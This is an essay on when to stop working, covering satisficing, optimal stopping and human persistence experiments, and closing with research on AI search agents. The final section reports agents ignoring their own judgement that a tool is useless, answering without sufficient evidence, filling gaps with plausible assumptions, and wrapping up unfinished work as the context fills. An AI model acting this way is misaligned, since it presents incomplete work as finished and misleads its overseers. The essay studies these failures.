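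Now suppose there is an even chance that the ground will prove unsuitable, in which case the study adds nothing, and that she will find out after the first week. If she commits to all three weeks, she expects to gain 6 points and spend 6, so she breaks even. If she plans to stop after a bad first week, she spends 2 points on that week and has an even chance of going on to spend 4 more and gain 12. That chance of a further net gain of 8 is worth 4 points on average, so the first week is worth doing.

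Hansen and Zilberstein turn this kind of planning into a general method. They work backwards from the last moment at which the program could run. At each moment and for each level of quality, they compare stopping with continuing and making the best choices afterwards. This produces a table of instructions, calculated in advance, that the program can look up as it runs. The calculation is small, on the order of 2,000 steps for ten levels of quality and twenty intervals.

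Filling in the performance profile is the difficult part, because it requires measuring how good the program's current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program can always measure the length of its current route, but not the length of the best one. A route of 260 miles is nearly optimal if the shortest possible route is 250 miles, but far too long if the shortest is 100. The officer doesn't even have a measure like mileage for a report. She can see that the draft has no price for land, but not how much better the best possible report would be.

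An officer who looks further ahead will also continue through some plateaus that never lead to improvement, so she needs separate rules for recognising when improvement has really ended. Hansen and Zilberstein's method helps only if the earlier runs in the profile included similar plateaus.

### Whether satisficing is optimal search in disguise

A searcher with a reservation value or one of Simon's aspiration levels takes the first option that reaches that threshold. Many economists concluded that satisficing is nothing new, because a person who stops at "good enough" is maximising once the cost of looking further is counted. Artinger and colleagues describe how economists in the 1970s began to treat reservation prices as aspiration levels, and how the best rule in many search problems turned out to be a threshold.

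Simon made an early version of this argument in the appendix to his 1955 paper on satisficing. His example is the man selling his house, who receives offers each day and sets a new acceptance price each morning. Simon showed that the best acceptance price for any day equals what the seller can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day and sets the best prices afterwards. If there is a final day on which he is bound to sell, he can work backwards from that day.

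For example, the seller might get one offer a day for four days, each equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and have to take the last one if he refuses the others. The last offer will average $15,000, so on the third day he should refuse anything lower. If he follows that plan, he can expect $16,250 on reaching the third day, so he should refuse anything lower than that on the second. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about $16,950 for the first day. His minimum falls because he can't go back to an offer he has refused. The officer can go back to an earlier draft, so her threshold would stay at 80 even if she had time for only four drafts.

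In the same appendix, Simon explained why he didn't think people do this. A seller can use an acceptance price just by comparing it with today's offer, but to calculate the best one he needs almost complete information about the odds of every later offer. Simon expected a seller without that information to start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in until he accepts one, "without ever making probability calculations".

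In the body of the paper, Simon accepted that if a person could measure the value of the options and the cost of finding them in one unit, there would be a best amount of persistence. But he thought that people generally don't know the costs or the weights needed to find it. He treated acting sensibly under those limits as a separate problem from removing them.

Part of the disagreement disappears when the odds are known. A person who stops at 80 in the officer's problem is both satisficing and optimising, while one who stops at 60 loses 5 points on average and has chosen badly. When the odds are unknown, describing the person as an optimiser explains very little, because an observer can justify almost any threshold by assuming a suitable cost per draft. A threshold of 60, for example, would be exactly right if each draft cost 8 points. The description therefore doesn't help a council decide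 whether its own standard is any good.

Artinger and colleagues also raise a regress problem, which they take from the economist John Conlisk. If thinking takes effort, then deciding how much to think also takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to put into that decision. In practice, the regress can stop wherever a calculation takes little enough effort to ignore, as when a program looks up the next step in a table it will use thousands of times. The effort of building such a table can't be spread over many uses when the work is a single flood report.

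#### When the odds are known and when they are not

Artinger and colleagues argue that each side is right about a different class of problem. They call these classes risk, where the decision maker knows all the odds, and uncertainty, where she can't even list the outcomes. Between them lies ambiguity, where she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Their example of uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice underlies much of modern economics. Someone planning a picnic can't know in advance everything that might happen, and Savage held that his theory did not apply to such cases.

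In some problems the odds are known but the calculation is too large. In an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, participants paid to uncover information about a set of products. A reservation-price method like Weitzman's finds the best order of search when there are three products with one unknown feature each, but nobody can calculate the best plan for eight products with nine features each. Participants appeared to compare stopping now with looking at one more feature, the same one-step check that Hansen and Zilberstein analyse.

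A simple rule can save effort and also be more accurate than a complicated one. Artinger and colleagues explain the gain in accuracy through the statistical tradeoff between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains on average because a method misdescribes the world. Variance is the error that comes from tuning the method to one limited sample, when another sample would have produced different settings. A complicated method usually has less bias and more variance. If the decision maker already knows the odds, she has nothing to estimate, so there is no variance and the method with the least bias is the most accurate. If she has to estimate the odds from scant evidence, a simple rule with few settings can be more accurate.

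The officer's threshold, for example, depends heavily on the highest score the agent can reach, and with only three drafts to go on, her estimate of that score would be little better than a guess. A more elaborate calculation based on that estimate would be no more reliable.

From this they derive conditions under which satisficing and other simple rules do well:

- The decision maker has little data. Şimşek and Buckmann tested simple rules on 63 sets of data and found that the rules did well when there were few examples to learn from, but that their advantage vanished as the number grew.
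- The rule has few settings to estimate, or none.
- The rule suits the structure of the problem. If one factor outweighs all the others combined, for example, a person who looks only at that factor makes the same choice as one who weighs them all.

A correct formula can need a surprising amount of data to do better than a crude one when its inputs have to be estimated. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared a standard method for choosing investments with dividing the money equally among them. With 25 investments, the standard method needed about 250 years of market data to do better. Equal division isn't satisficing, because it involves no search and no aspiration level, but it shows how well a crude rule can do when data is limited.

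Artinger and colleagues point out that their reasoning about bias and variance assumes a stable world, in which the past is at least a fair sample of the future. If the world is changing, a method that relies on estimates from past data has no reliable evidence to work from. They also argue that a decision maker can't calculate the best balance between bias and variance, because that would require knowing the true process behind the data.

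Much of their strongest evidence concerns predictions that researchers can check, such as which customers will buy again or which of two houses is worth more. Deciding when a flood report is finished has no right answer of that kind, so the evidence supports a simple standard for the council mainly by analogy. It also shows that having more data would weaken the case for a simple standard. An operator who has an agent write hundreds of similar reports a month, and checks how they turn out, has the data that the council lacks and could reasonably calculate a threshold.

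### Which inputs the council can estimate

To use the formula, an overseer needs the cost of another try, the likely quality of the result, the quality of the current draft, and some way to compare quality with cost.

The cost of a try is the easiest figure to find. The council knows what a week of the officer's time costs, and an operator can read the cost of an agent's last run from the bill. Delay is harder to price because its cost can jump. A seventh week might cost the council only the officer's salary, but missing the budget meeting might delay it by a year. Moderate errors in the cost do little harm. The table shows the officer's results when she has one figure wrong. Her scores actually run from 0 to 100, and a draft actually costs 2 points.

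| What she believes | Threshold | Drafts on average | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures correct | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| A draft costs 4 points | 72 | 3.5 | 79 |
| A draft costs half a point | 90 | 10 | 75 |
| Scores stop at 70 | 53 | 2.1 | 72 |

If she estimates the cost of another round at twice its true value, she loses only about one point. Misjudging the range of scores does more harm, even if she guesses too low. If she thinks the agent can reach 80 when it can't, she never stops.

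If there have been many similar tries, an overseer can estimate how good the next one is likely to be. In a paper posted online in 2013, Horsch and Poole collected data on how much a program gained by running longer, and used the data to estimate the value of further computation on quite different problems. They report that two features of the program gave reasonable estimates. The program solved formal decision problems, in which the value of an answer is a number. Someone who runs an agent on many similar research requests could try the same method with scores from human readers, although the estimates would be only as good as the scores.

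The council has one flood report and can judge the draft only against its own minimums. Simon's point about weights applies here too, because data can't settle how much the council should pay for a clearer report, and the councillors have to decide that among themselves.

The council can still use the formula to work out how likely a discovery must be for another week to be worth its cost. If a week costs £1,000 and a mistake £3,000, as before, the chance of preventing the mistake must be better than one in three. If the mistake would lead the council to build the wrong scheme and waste £300,000, the chance only has to be better than one in 300. The councillors may be unable to say whether it is 2 per cent or 10 per cent, but in the second case either would justify the week.

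The method works for mistakes that the council can name. It can estimate the loss from a farmer's refusal to sell, because it knows that the farmers haven't answered. It can't do so for a problem that nobody has thought of, and another week's most valuable finding may be a problem like that. If the council counts only the gains it can foresee, it will tend to undervalue weeks spent looking in new places compared with weeks spent improving the draft.

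## How people decide to stop, and how their judgement goes wrong

People who run projects rarely do calculations like these. Economists and psychologists have studied what people do instead, mostly using tasks that last a few minutes and have countable results. Those tasks are very different from a flood report, but they let researchers compare what people gave up by stopping with what they thought they were giving up.

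### Stopping at a fixed level

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested Simon's rule on students at New York University, who had to pick the largest of several sums of money. Each sum was a string of additions and subtractions written in words, so students had to do some arithmetic to find its value. Each student was paid the value of two of her choices, drawn at random.

The screen showed 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with three or seven operations. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They failed to pick the largest sum almost 38 per cent of the time and gave up $3.12 a round on average, or 17 per cent of the most they could have earned. With 40 sums of seven operations each, they failed 65 per cent of the time.

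These results do not show whether the students fell short because they stopped at a sum that seemed good enough or because they worked out every sum but made mistakes. To find out, the experimenters ran a second version with 76 students. Each student had two minutes and could change her selection at any time. The computer picked a random moment in that period, which she learned only afterwards, and recorded whatever she had selected then as her choice. This gave her a reason to keep her best find so far selected, so her changes of selection left a record of her search.

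A student who works out one sum at a time should only ever switch to a larger one. For almost 70 per cent of the students, more than nine switches in ten fitted this pattern, far more than random choices would produce. Most students also stopped early if, and only if, they had found a sum above a certain level, as Simon's rule predicts. Caplin and colleagues tried to explain the same data by arithmetic mistakes alone. They had to assume very large mistakes, and even then the model predicted better choices from the long, complicated lists than the students made.

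The students' level rose with the number of sums on the screen, although an optimal searcher who can go back to earlier finds would keep the same level however many options remain. In the second version, a late find was less likely to count towards a student's pay, so the best plan was to lower the level as time passed. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that students did this. They suggest that people use a fixed level as a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, and do not adjust it finely to each one.

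Time pressure seems to complicate the pattern. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose among different numbers of options under a time limit. People chose well among the items they had looked at, but their stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

These experiments support Simon where a person can tell whether an option has reached the level. A student can calculate what a sum is worth, but the planning officer can only form an opinion of her draft. Her choice among schemes is more like the experiments, and her file would show how she searched. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, points out that a satisficer chooses the last option she looked at, unless she looked at all of them. If the officer examined two more schemes after the basin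 and then recommended the basin, she was not taking the first scheme that met a fixed standard.

### Deciding that one knows enough

The officer spends much of her time gathering information, and she has to judge when she knows enough. *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination* (Pitts and Browne, 1998) describes four rules that earlier researchers proposed for how people make this judgement.

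| Rule | The person stops when | The officer stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude threshold | her belief that she has enough evidence reaches a set level | she feels sure enough to defend the draft to the council |
| Difference threshold | the latest piece of information adds too little | the third engineer tells her almost nothing new |
| Mental list | she has found something for every item on a list in her head | she has a price, a map and a house count for each scheme |
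| Representational stability | her picture of the problem no longer changes | another week of reading leaves her view of the flooding as it was |

Each of these rules can mislead her. A mental list, like a written checklist, omits any problem she has never thought of. Her picture of the problem may be stable only because she has talked to three engineers who all think about the river, and a short talk with one householder who has a wet cellar would change it. If she uses the difference threshold, she judges how much the next piece of information will add by how much the last one added, so she would end a three-week groundwater study after an uneventful first week.

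Pitts and Browne tested practising systems analysts, who work out what a new computer system has to do, with at least two years' experience. Each analyst interviewed a user about a proposed website for buying groceries. The same person played the user every time and answered from note cards, so the researchers could compare how many requirements each analyst obtained. The researchers inferred which stopping rule each analyst had followed from what the analyst said while thinking aloud during the task and from a questionnaire afterwards.

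The researchers then randomly gave each analyst one of two sets of prompts and asked them to reconsider the task. One set contained the questions who, what, why, where, when and how. The other contained instructions to look for causes and analogies, build scenarios, give examples and argue against what they had so far.

According to the paper's abstract, the analysts applied their rules badly and stopped too early, and the second set of prompts reduced that risk. But the results section contains no figures, only a promise of the analysis by May 1998, so the paper doesn't show how large either effect was. The experiment's design is still valuable because it gave experienced people a task with no natural end, which is closer to the officer's work than choosing among sums of money. The second set of prompts would also be easy for her to try. Asking what would make the basin fail takes a minute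 and might lead her to the farmers.

### The question a worker asks herself

The same person may stop at different times depending on the question she has in mind. Martin, Ward and colleagues (1993), in *Mood as Input*, gave people in good and bad moods different instructions about when to stop. Among those told to stop when they thought it was a good time, or when they felt like stopping, people in good moods stopped sooner. Among those told to stop when they no longer enjoyed the task, people in bad moods stopped sooner.

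Martin and colleagues propose that a mood has no fixed effect on effort, because people have to interpret what it means for the work. Someone in a good mood who asks "have I done enough?" can take the mood as a sign that the work has gone well and stop, but if she asks "do I still want to go on?", she can take it as a sign that she is enjoying herself and continue.

Suppose a councillor praises the officer's presentation on another subject one Friday afternoon. If the officer then rereads her flood draft, she is more likely to judge it good enough than she would have been on Thursday, although the draft is the same. Her mood will change many times in six weeks, so it matters mainly on the day she decides. Waiting until Monday, or checking the draft against the council's written minimums, should remove most of the effect.

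When nobody gives people a stopping rule, they have to choose their own test for when to stop. In *Persistence of brainstorming groups*, Nijstad and colleagues (1999) asked individuals, pairs, and groups of four and six to brainstorm without a time limit. Larger groups continued for longer, while how much people enjoyed the topic made no difference. The researchers thought this fit the idea that people stop when they expect too little in return for further effort, rather than when they are satisfied or bored. This is a rough version of asking whether another round is worth the effort.

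The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. A good mood should, if anything, make people more hopeful about their next idea, so cheerful people who ask what more effort would bring should work longer. But when Martin and colleagues' participants were free to stop when they liked, those in good moods stopped sooner, as if they were asking whether they had done enough. The question people ask by default may depend on the task. Either way, a council that wants the officer to ask a particular question should tell her which one.

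In *Persistence in brainstorming*, Nijstad, van Vianen and colleagues (2004) told half of their college student participants to continue until they ran out of ideas, and the other half to continue until they were satisfied. Under both instructions, three people brainstorming together persisted longer than three people working separately. Women persisted longer when told to continue until satisfied, and men when told to continue until they ran out of ideas, perhaps because they judged their own performance differently. One experiment with students is too little evidence for planning a project team.

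Groups may persist longer because their members notice lulls less. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Nijstad and two colleagues later suggested that working in a group gives people a sense of continuous activity. Members may then feel productive because the group is making progress, even when they are adding nothing themselves.

Groups that talk together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, but in the 1999 experiments the larger groups recovered much of this loss by continuing for longer. However, each extra hour with six people takes up six hours of work. If the council sets up a working party of six on flooding, it shouldn't treat the length of the meetings as evidence that they were worth holding.

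### Expecting too little from further work

People who stop when they expect too little from further effort will stop at the right time only if their expectations are accurate. Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, tested the accuracy of such expectations in seven studies. In most of them, participants worked on a task for a few minutes, predicted how much more they would produce in a second period of the same length, and then worked for that period. The table gives the average number of ideas or solutions in the second period for four of the studies.

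| Task | Participants | Length of each period | Expected | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original food and drink for Thanksgiving | 24 students | 10 minutes | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Creative ways to use peanut butter | 99 online participants | 2 minutes | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Common ways to use peanut butter | 100 online participants | 2 minutes | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Puzzles: find a word that links three others | 75 online participants | 4 minutes | 6.3 | 8.7 |
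| Arithmetic problems | 74 online participants | 4 minutes | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Endings for a comedy scene | 45 comedy performers | 4 minutes | 5.3 | 6.1 |

People underestimated their output most on the tasks that needed the most invention, and were about right on arithmetic. They correctly expected ideas to come more slowly in the second period, but they exaggerated the decline. The students with the Thanksgiving task produced 21.8 ideas in their first ten minutes and expected to produce 55 per cent fewer in the next ten, but the real drop was 31 per cent. Independent raters scored the later ideas slightly higher for originality, at 1.88 against 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 3.

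In their fourth study, Lucas and Nordgren checked whether making a prediction had led people to produce more. Participants who made a prediction came up with 8.70 further uses for a cardboard box on average, compared with 8.65 for those who didn't, so predicting seems to have made no difference.

One proposed explanation is that inventive work feels hard even when it is going well, because most attempts fail, and people take the difficulty as a sign that little more will come. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people underestimate how much more they will produce. On the word puzzles, people who found the first period harder underestimated by more, but the correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences between people. On arithmetic the correlation was close to zero, though the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance.

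In the last study, participants spent four minutes thinking of ways for a charity to raise money, earning 2 cents an idea. They could then pay to continue for four more minutes, and they learned that earlier participants had earned about 10 cents in that time. When continuing cost 1 cent, 32 of 46 paid, and when it cost 6 cents, 17 of 45 did. Participants who had found the first period difficult were less likely to pay, even after the researchers allowed for how many ideas they had produced.

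Lucas and Nordgren's study shows that a feeling of difficulty puts people off continuing, but not that those who stopped had chosen badly. They conclude that the 42 people who declined to continue lost money by it. Those people earned 17 cents on average, while a separate group of 49, who had to work for both periods, earned 30. But the people who chose to continue earned nearly 40 cents before the fee. If the separate group contained the same mix of people, and they worked as hard as they would have with a choice, those who would have declined must have earned only about 19 cents in the full eight minutes. That is 2 cents more than the decliners earned in four minutes, which is less than the 6-cent fee most of them had refused. With groups this small, the estimate of 19 cents could easily be wrong by 10 cents in either direction.

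Experience seems to help. The comedy performers, who had seven years' experience on average, underestimated their output by about 12 per cent, against 35 per cent for the students. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and the more experienced performers predicted no more accurately than the others. Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming*, an article from Nordgren's business school, describes related research in which people predicted how their creativity would change over a session. Those who seldom did creative work expected it to decline, and those with a lot of creative experience expected it to stay about the same, but it rose in both groups.

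The sessions in the 2015 studies lasted between 4 and 20 minutes, and a Kellogg Insight article (2016) notes that the results may not apply to work that takes hours, days or weeks. An officer who has thought about a river for six weeks may really have run out of ideas. The studies also mostly counted ideas, whereas the council needs one good scheme.

The 2016 article also gives Nordgren's advice to judge the solutions found so far and continue if they are inadequate. This is Simon's rule again, and it spares the officer from having to predict how many ideas will come. If she does want to predict, she can write down what she expects from another half-day before starting it, then compare that with the result. After a few half-days she will know whether she tends to expect too little.

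None of the people in these studies had an AI agent to produce ideas. If difficulty discourages people, an officer who reads an agent's ideas should be less tempted to stop early, because reading them is easy. But she might continue too long, because requesting another list takes almost no effort and each new one looks like progress. Both effects are guesses based on Lucas and Nordgren's explanation, and testing them would take a new experiment.

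### Stopping because the answer pleases

An officer can stop too early out of discouragement, whichever answer she prefers. She makes a different error if she checks her results as they come in and stops once she likes them.

Suppose the council will build the basin only if it costs no more than £4 million, and the officer hopes it will. The true cost is higher, but each independent engineer's estimate has a 30 per cent chance of coming in under the limit. The first estimate is £4.3 million, so she asks for another, which she wouldn't have done if it had been £3.9 million. She is willing to get up to three estimates and stops as soon as one is under the limit. At the outset, her chance of getting such an estimate was 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If she had planned to get three estimates and use the middle one, the chance of that figure being under the limit would have been about 22 per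 cent.

She can do this without being dishonest. Each extra estimate seems like extra care, and her report can truthfully cite a qualified engineer. The result is biased because she looks further only when she dislikes the answer.

The same thing happens when someone keeps checking one set of data while collecting it. Suppose the officer wants to know whether households prefer the basin to the wall, when in fact they are evenly split. She phones ten households and will report a clear preference for the basin if at least eight choose it. Otherwise she phones ten more and requires 14 out of 20, and if that fails she phones another ten and requires 20 out of 30. If she looked only once, each threshold would mislead her about one time in twenty. Because she looks up to three times, her overall chance of being misled is higher.

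| Households phoned | Needed for the basin | Chance of a false result by now | Stricter requirement | Chance of a false result by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 9 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 14 | 8.9% | 15 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 10.7% | 21 | 3.8% |

Suppose a pollster checks her data after each batch of responses and stops when she finds a statistically significant majority. By the third look, she is about twice as likely to report a preference that doesn't exist as she would be with a single look. For a standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level on equal batches of data, the chance of a false result rises to about 14 per cent with five looks and 19 per cent with ten. If she continued indefinitely, she would eventually find a significant majority even in an evenly divided town.

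She can prevent this by fixing the number of calls in advance. If she phones 30 households whatever happens and counts once, the chance of a false result stays at 4.9 per cent. She can also keep the option of stopping early if, before she starts, she sets a stricter requirement for each look, as in the last two columns. Medical researchers use such corrections so that they can end a trial early if a treatment is clearly working. The drawback is that a real preference for the basin has to be stronger, or the officer has to make more calls, before she can report it.

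None of this is an argument against satisficing itself. Simon's house seller can stop at the first good offer because an offer of $16,000 is worth $16,000 however many others came before it. But the officer's estimates and phone calls are only evidence about a cost or an opinion, and some of that evidence is wrong by chance. If she stops when the evidence is favourable, she is more likely to stop when errors have made it look better than it should.

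Scores for drafts have the same weakness, because a score is only an estimate of the draft's quality. Suppose the officer has an AI agent write complete reports until one scores above 80, when every draft is really worth 70. Her scores vary with her attention and with how smoothly a draft reads, and are equally likely to fall anywhere from 55 to 85. One draft in six will pass, so after six drafts on average she will accept a report that is no better than the first. She can check this by giving the accepted draft to a colleague who doesn't know its score or how many drafts came before it. If his scores are as variable as hers but independent of them, he will give it 70 on average.

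## When an AI agent decides by itself that it is done

The planning officer may ask herself once or twice a week whether her draft is finished, but an AI agent faces that decision at every step, because in each reply it either requests another action or ends the work.

### How a run ends

When the model replies without requesting another action, the harness treats the reply as the final report. Some harnesses instead give the model a "finish" action, which it calls with its answer. Any budget limit restricts the length of a run, and so does the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), because the record of the run grows with every action.

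This loop doesn't require the model to compare its report with the council's standard before it stops. The harness treats a final reply the same way after two searches as after two hundred. If the steps run out and the harness prompts the model to write up what it has, the result may read as though the agent had finished. The officer should therefore ask for a note of how each run ended.

### Searching with a broken tool

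Stopping should be easy when the work is clearly no longer producing anything. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven agents whose search tool sometimes returned nothing relevant. The agents were three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B), a larger one (Qwen3-32B), two of Anthropic's models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5), and Search-R1, a small model trained to search.

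The questions came from HotpotQA, a public dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs. An agent had eight actions in total and could use each one to search the library, look for a keyword in the article it had found, or finish with an answer. An unanswered question counted as wrong.

The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's library, so the agent still received fluent text, but about something else. The tool followed one of six schedules: it worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or failed from the third result on.

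Under these schedules, the number of useless results in a row helps an agent judge whether the tool will recover. Suppose all six schedules are equally likely and a result is useless only when the tool has failed. If the first result is useless, four schedules remain possible and the tool recovers in three of them, so another search is sensible. If the first three are useless, the chance of recovery is one in two, and after four the tool must be broken for good. In practice, a working search can also return a useless paragraph, so an agent needs slightly more evidence. On a separate set of practice questions, the researchers found that leaving after five useless results in a row worked best.

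They measured an agent's judgments separately from its actions. After each result, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the last result had been useful, and took a one-word reply. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't affect the agent's next action. For most runs, they did this afterwards by replaying the recorded conversation.

Every agent whose judgements were recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The agents didn't call everything useless, since most of them called a paragraph that held the needed facts useful 77 to 98 per cent of the time when they first saw it. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57 per cent of the time.

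Most of the agents rarely acted on these judgements. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven each answered at most 7 per cent of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of 284 questions, but when the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right from memory.

An agent might keep searching because it expects the next search to succeed. The researchers asked three small models, again on a copy, to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at 32 of them. A model's stated probability is weak evidence of what drives it, but these figures do not suggest that the agents kept searching out of optimism.

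### Telling the time from counting failures

An agent that stops more often late in a run may be reacting to bad results or only to the number of steps it has taken. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step after different histories. Suppose an agent has had five results. In one history it judged all five useless, and in the other it judged the second useful and the last three useless. An agent that reacts to consecutive bad results should stop and answer more often in the first history, while one that reacts only to the number of steps should do so equally often in both.

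The four open models answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often in the first kind of history. That could be reasonable, since an agent that has seen something useful has something to answer with. After the researchers allowed for this with a statistical model, each further useless result changed the small models' chance of answering by only one or two percentage points, in the wrong direction.

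In the agents' defense, their instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions, the penalty for not answering, or whether they could answer from memory. The researchers added such information in separate versions, and in two versions they also had the harness act. The table shows the share of questions that each open model answered correctly, averaged over the six schedules.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
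|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 19% | 26% | 45% | 51% |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21% | 27% | 42% | 52% |
| Permission, budget and countdown | 33% | 31% | 46% | 58% |
| Permission and a written rule to answer after five useless results | 21% | 27% | 44% | 53% |
| Budget and a price for each search | 33% | 32% | 46% | 58% |
| Running count of useless results | 36% | 27% | 43% | not run |
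| Harness enforces the five-result rule | 24% | 33% | 47% | 57% |
| Budget and enforced rule together | 38% | 34% | 48% | 58% |

Permission made Qwen3-8B answer sooner, regardless of the evidence. When the tool would have recovered after three bad results, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55 per cent of questions. The behaviour of the other two small models hardly changed.

When the prompt stated the budget, the small models did answer, but mostly on the last action. Measured only by correct answers, this worked about as well as the enforced rule, and better for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then raised the budget from 8 actions to 16. The next table covers questions on which the tool failed throughout, and gives the median action at which the agent answered and its average number of tool calls.

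| Model | Answers at action, budget stated | Tool calls, budget stated | Answers at action, rule enforced | Tool calls, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

The small models kept working until the deadline. With a later deadline, they made about twice as many calls to a broken tool and got no more answers right. The success rates didn't reveal this because the extra calls do no harm when searches are free. But an officer who pays for each action and gives her agent a generous budget "to be safe" would pay for all the extra calls.

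Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the rule when it was spelled out, and only partly. Showing the agents a running count of their useless results, and asking them to weigh continuing against answering, didn't make them stop based on that count either. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best when the prompt set a penalty for each search. With the broken tool, it then answered almost every question regardless of the evidence it had seen. It got 66 per cent right over the six schedules, compared with 61 per cent on the same questions with the enforced rule. The comparison is biased towards the penalty, because the researchers had fixed some formatting problems before testing it.

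#### What the enforced rule can and cannot do

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search actions after five useless judgements in a row, so the model can only answer. This raised success by 3 to 6 points for the open models and by 10 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The pattern held on 300 new questions. On a second task, checking whether claims were true, success rose by 13 to 20 points, partly because a guess on that task is right half the time.

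A crude detector, which called a result useless if it shared few words with the question, did about as well as the models' own verdicts, so the agents' judgement was apparently not the main limitation. The important thing was that something acted on the signal.

A limit of five bad results suits tools that recover early. When the tool recovered only after five bad results, the rule made the agent leave just before the recovery, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41 to 20 per cent. Real tools also fail in subtler ways than returning a paragraph on the wrong subject. When the paragraphs were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, the open models still called 84 to 97 per cent of them useless, and still gave an answer on only 2 to 23 per cent of questions after five such paragraphs in a row.

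Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have taken effect. The model scored 2 points higher overall with the rule on 100 questions, which could be chance.

### Answering before the evidence is in

An agent whose tool has failed has little to write up, but when searches return something plausible, agents often answer too early. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark for detecting this mistake. Experts labelled more than 1,800 steps in 190 recorded runs of search agents, marking for each search whether the evidence was clear and whether it was sufficient to answer the question. An agent answers too early if it answers without evidence that is both clear and sufficient, and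 is too cautious if it has such evidence and doesn't answer. Language models then applied the same scheme to 28,493 runs.

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5 per cent of runs.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong, because SeekBench counts even a correct answer from memory as too early. By the same standard, an agent whose tool never works should never answer. Zhang and colleagues' enforced rule makes an agent do what SeekBench counts as a fault, but the two standards suit different tasks. In a quiz, a guess from memory carries no penalty, while a blank answer is certain to fail. In a flood report, a river level recalled from memory is worse than an acknowledged gap. After five useless searches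 for the level, the officer would want the agent to stop searching and write that it had not found one.

DOGBENCH tests work more like hers. In each of its 292 tasks, an agent gets a software project and either a change to the code or a reported gap in the user guide. The agent has to decide whether the guide needs an update and, if so, write one that an experienced technical writer would accept. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100 on the 117 tasks held back for the main comparison.

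In an audit of 1,267 of the agents' updates, the researchers used the recorded runs to trace the causes of faults. In 30 per cent of cases, the agent stopped looking once it found one plausible page to edit, and left other affected pages out of date. In 33 per cent, it stopped before it reached the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a reasonable-sounding assumption. A single case could have both causes. The researchers inferred these causes from the records and didn't test them by experiment, and two of them work for a company that sells documentation agents.

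These runs weren't short. Agents spent about the same effort on hard tasks as on easy ones, with a correlation of about 0.03 between difficulty and the number of tool actions. Run length also had no clear relation to the cause of failure. An agent could stop investigating early and then spend a long time drafting and polishing an incomplete account. A council that checked only the hours worked or the bill could not tell whether the agent had looked in the right places.

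### Wrapping up as the context window fills

Agents can also stop early because they have been running for a long time. When Anthropic built harnesses for long software projects, its engineers saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin to wrap up unfinished work as it neared what it treated as the limit of its context window, which they call "context anxiety". The term describes a behaviour, and their account doesn't depend on the model feeling anything.

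They first tried compaction, in which the harness summarises the early part of the conversation so that the same agent can continue with a shorter record. This wasn't enough with Sonnet 4.5, so they then used context resets, in which the harness starts a fresh agent with an empty window and a file from its predecessor describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem but made the system slower, more complicated and more expensive. A fresh agent also can't easily pick up the work if the file leaves out something it needs.

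The resets soon became unnecessary. One Anthropic article reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour, and another, *Scaling Managed Agents*, calls it "gone" and the resets "dead weight". Neither article gives measurements, so it is unclear how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how completely the behaviour disappeared in later models.

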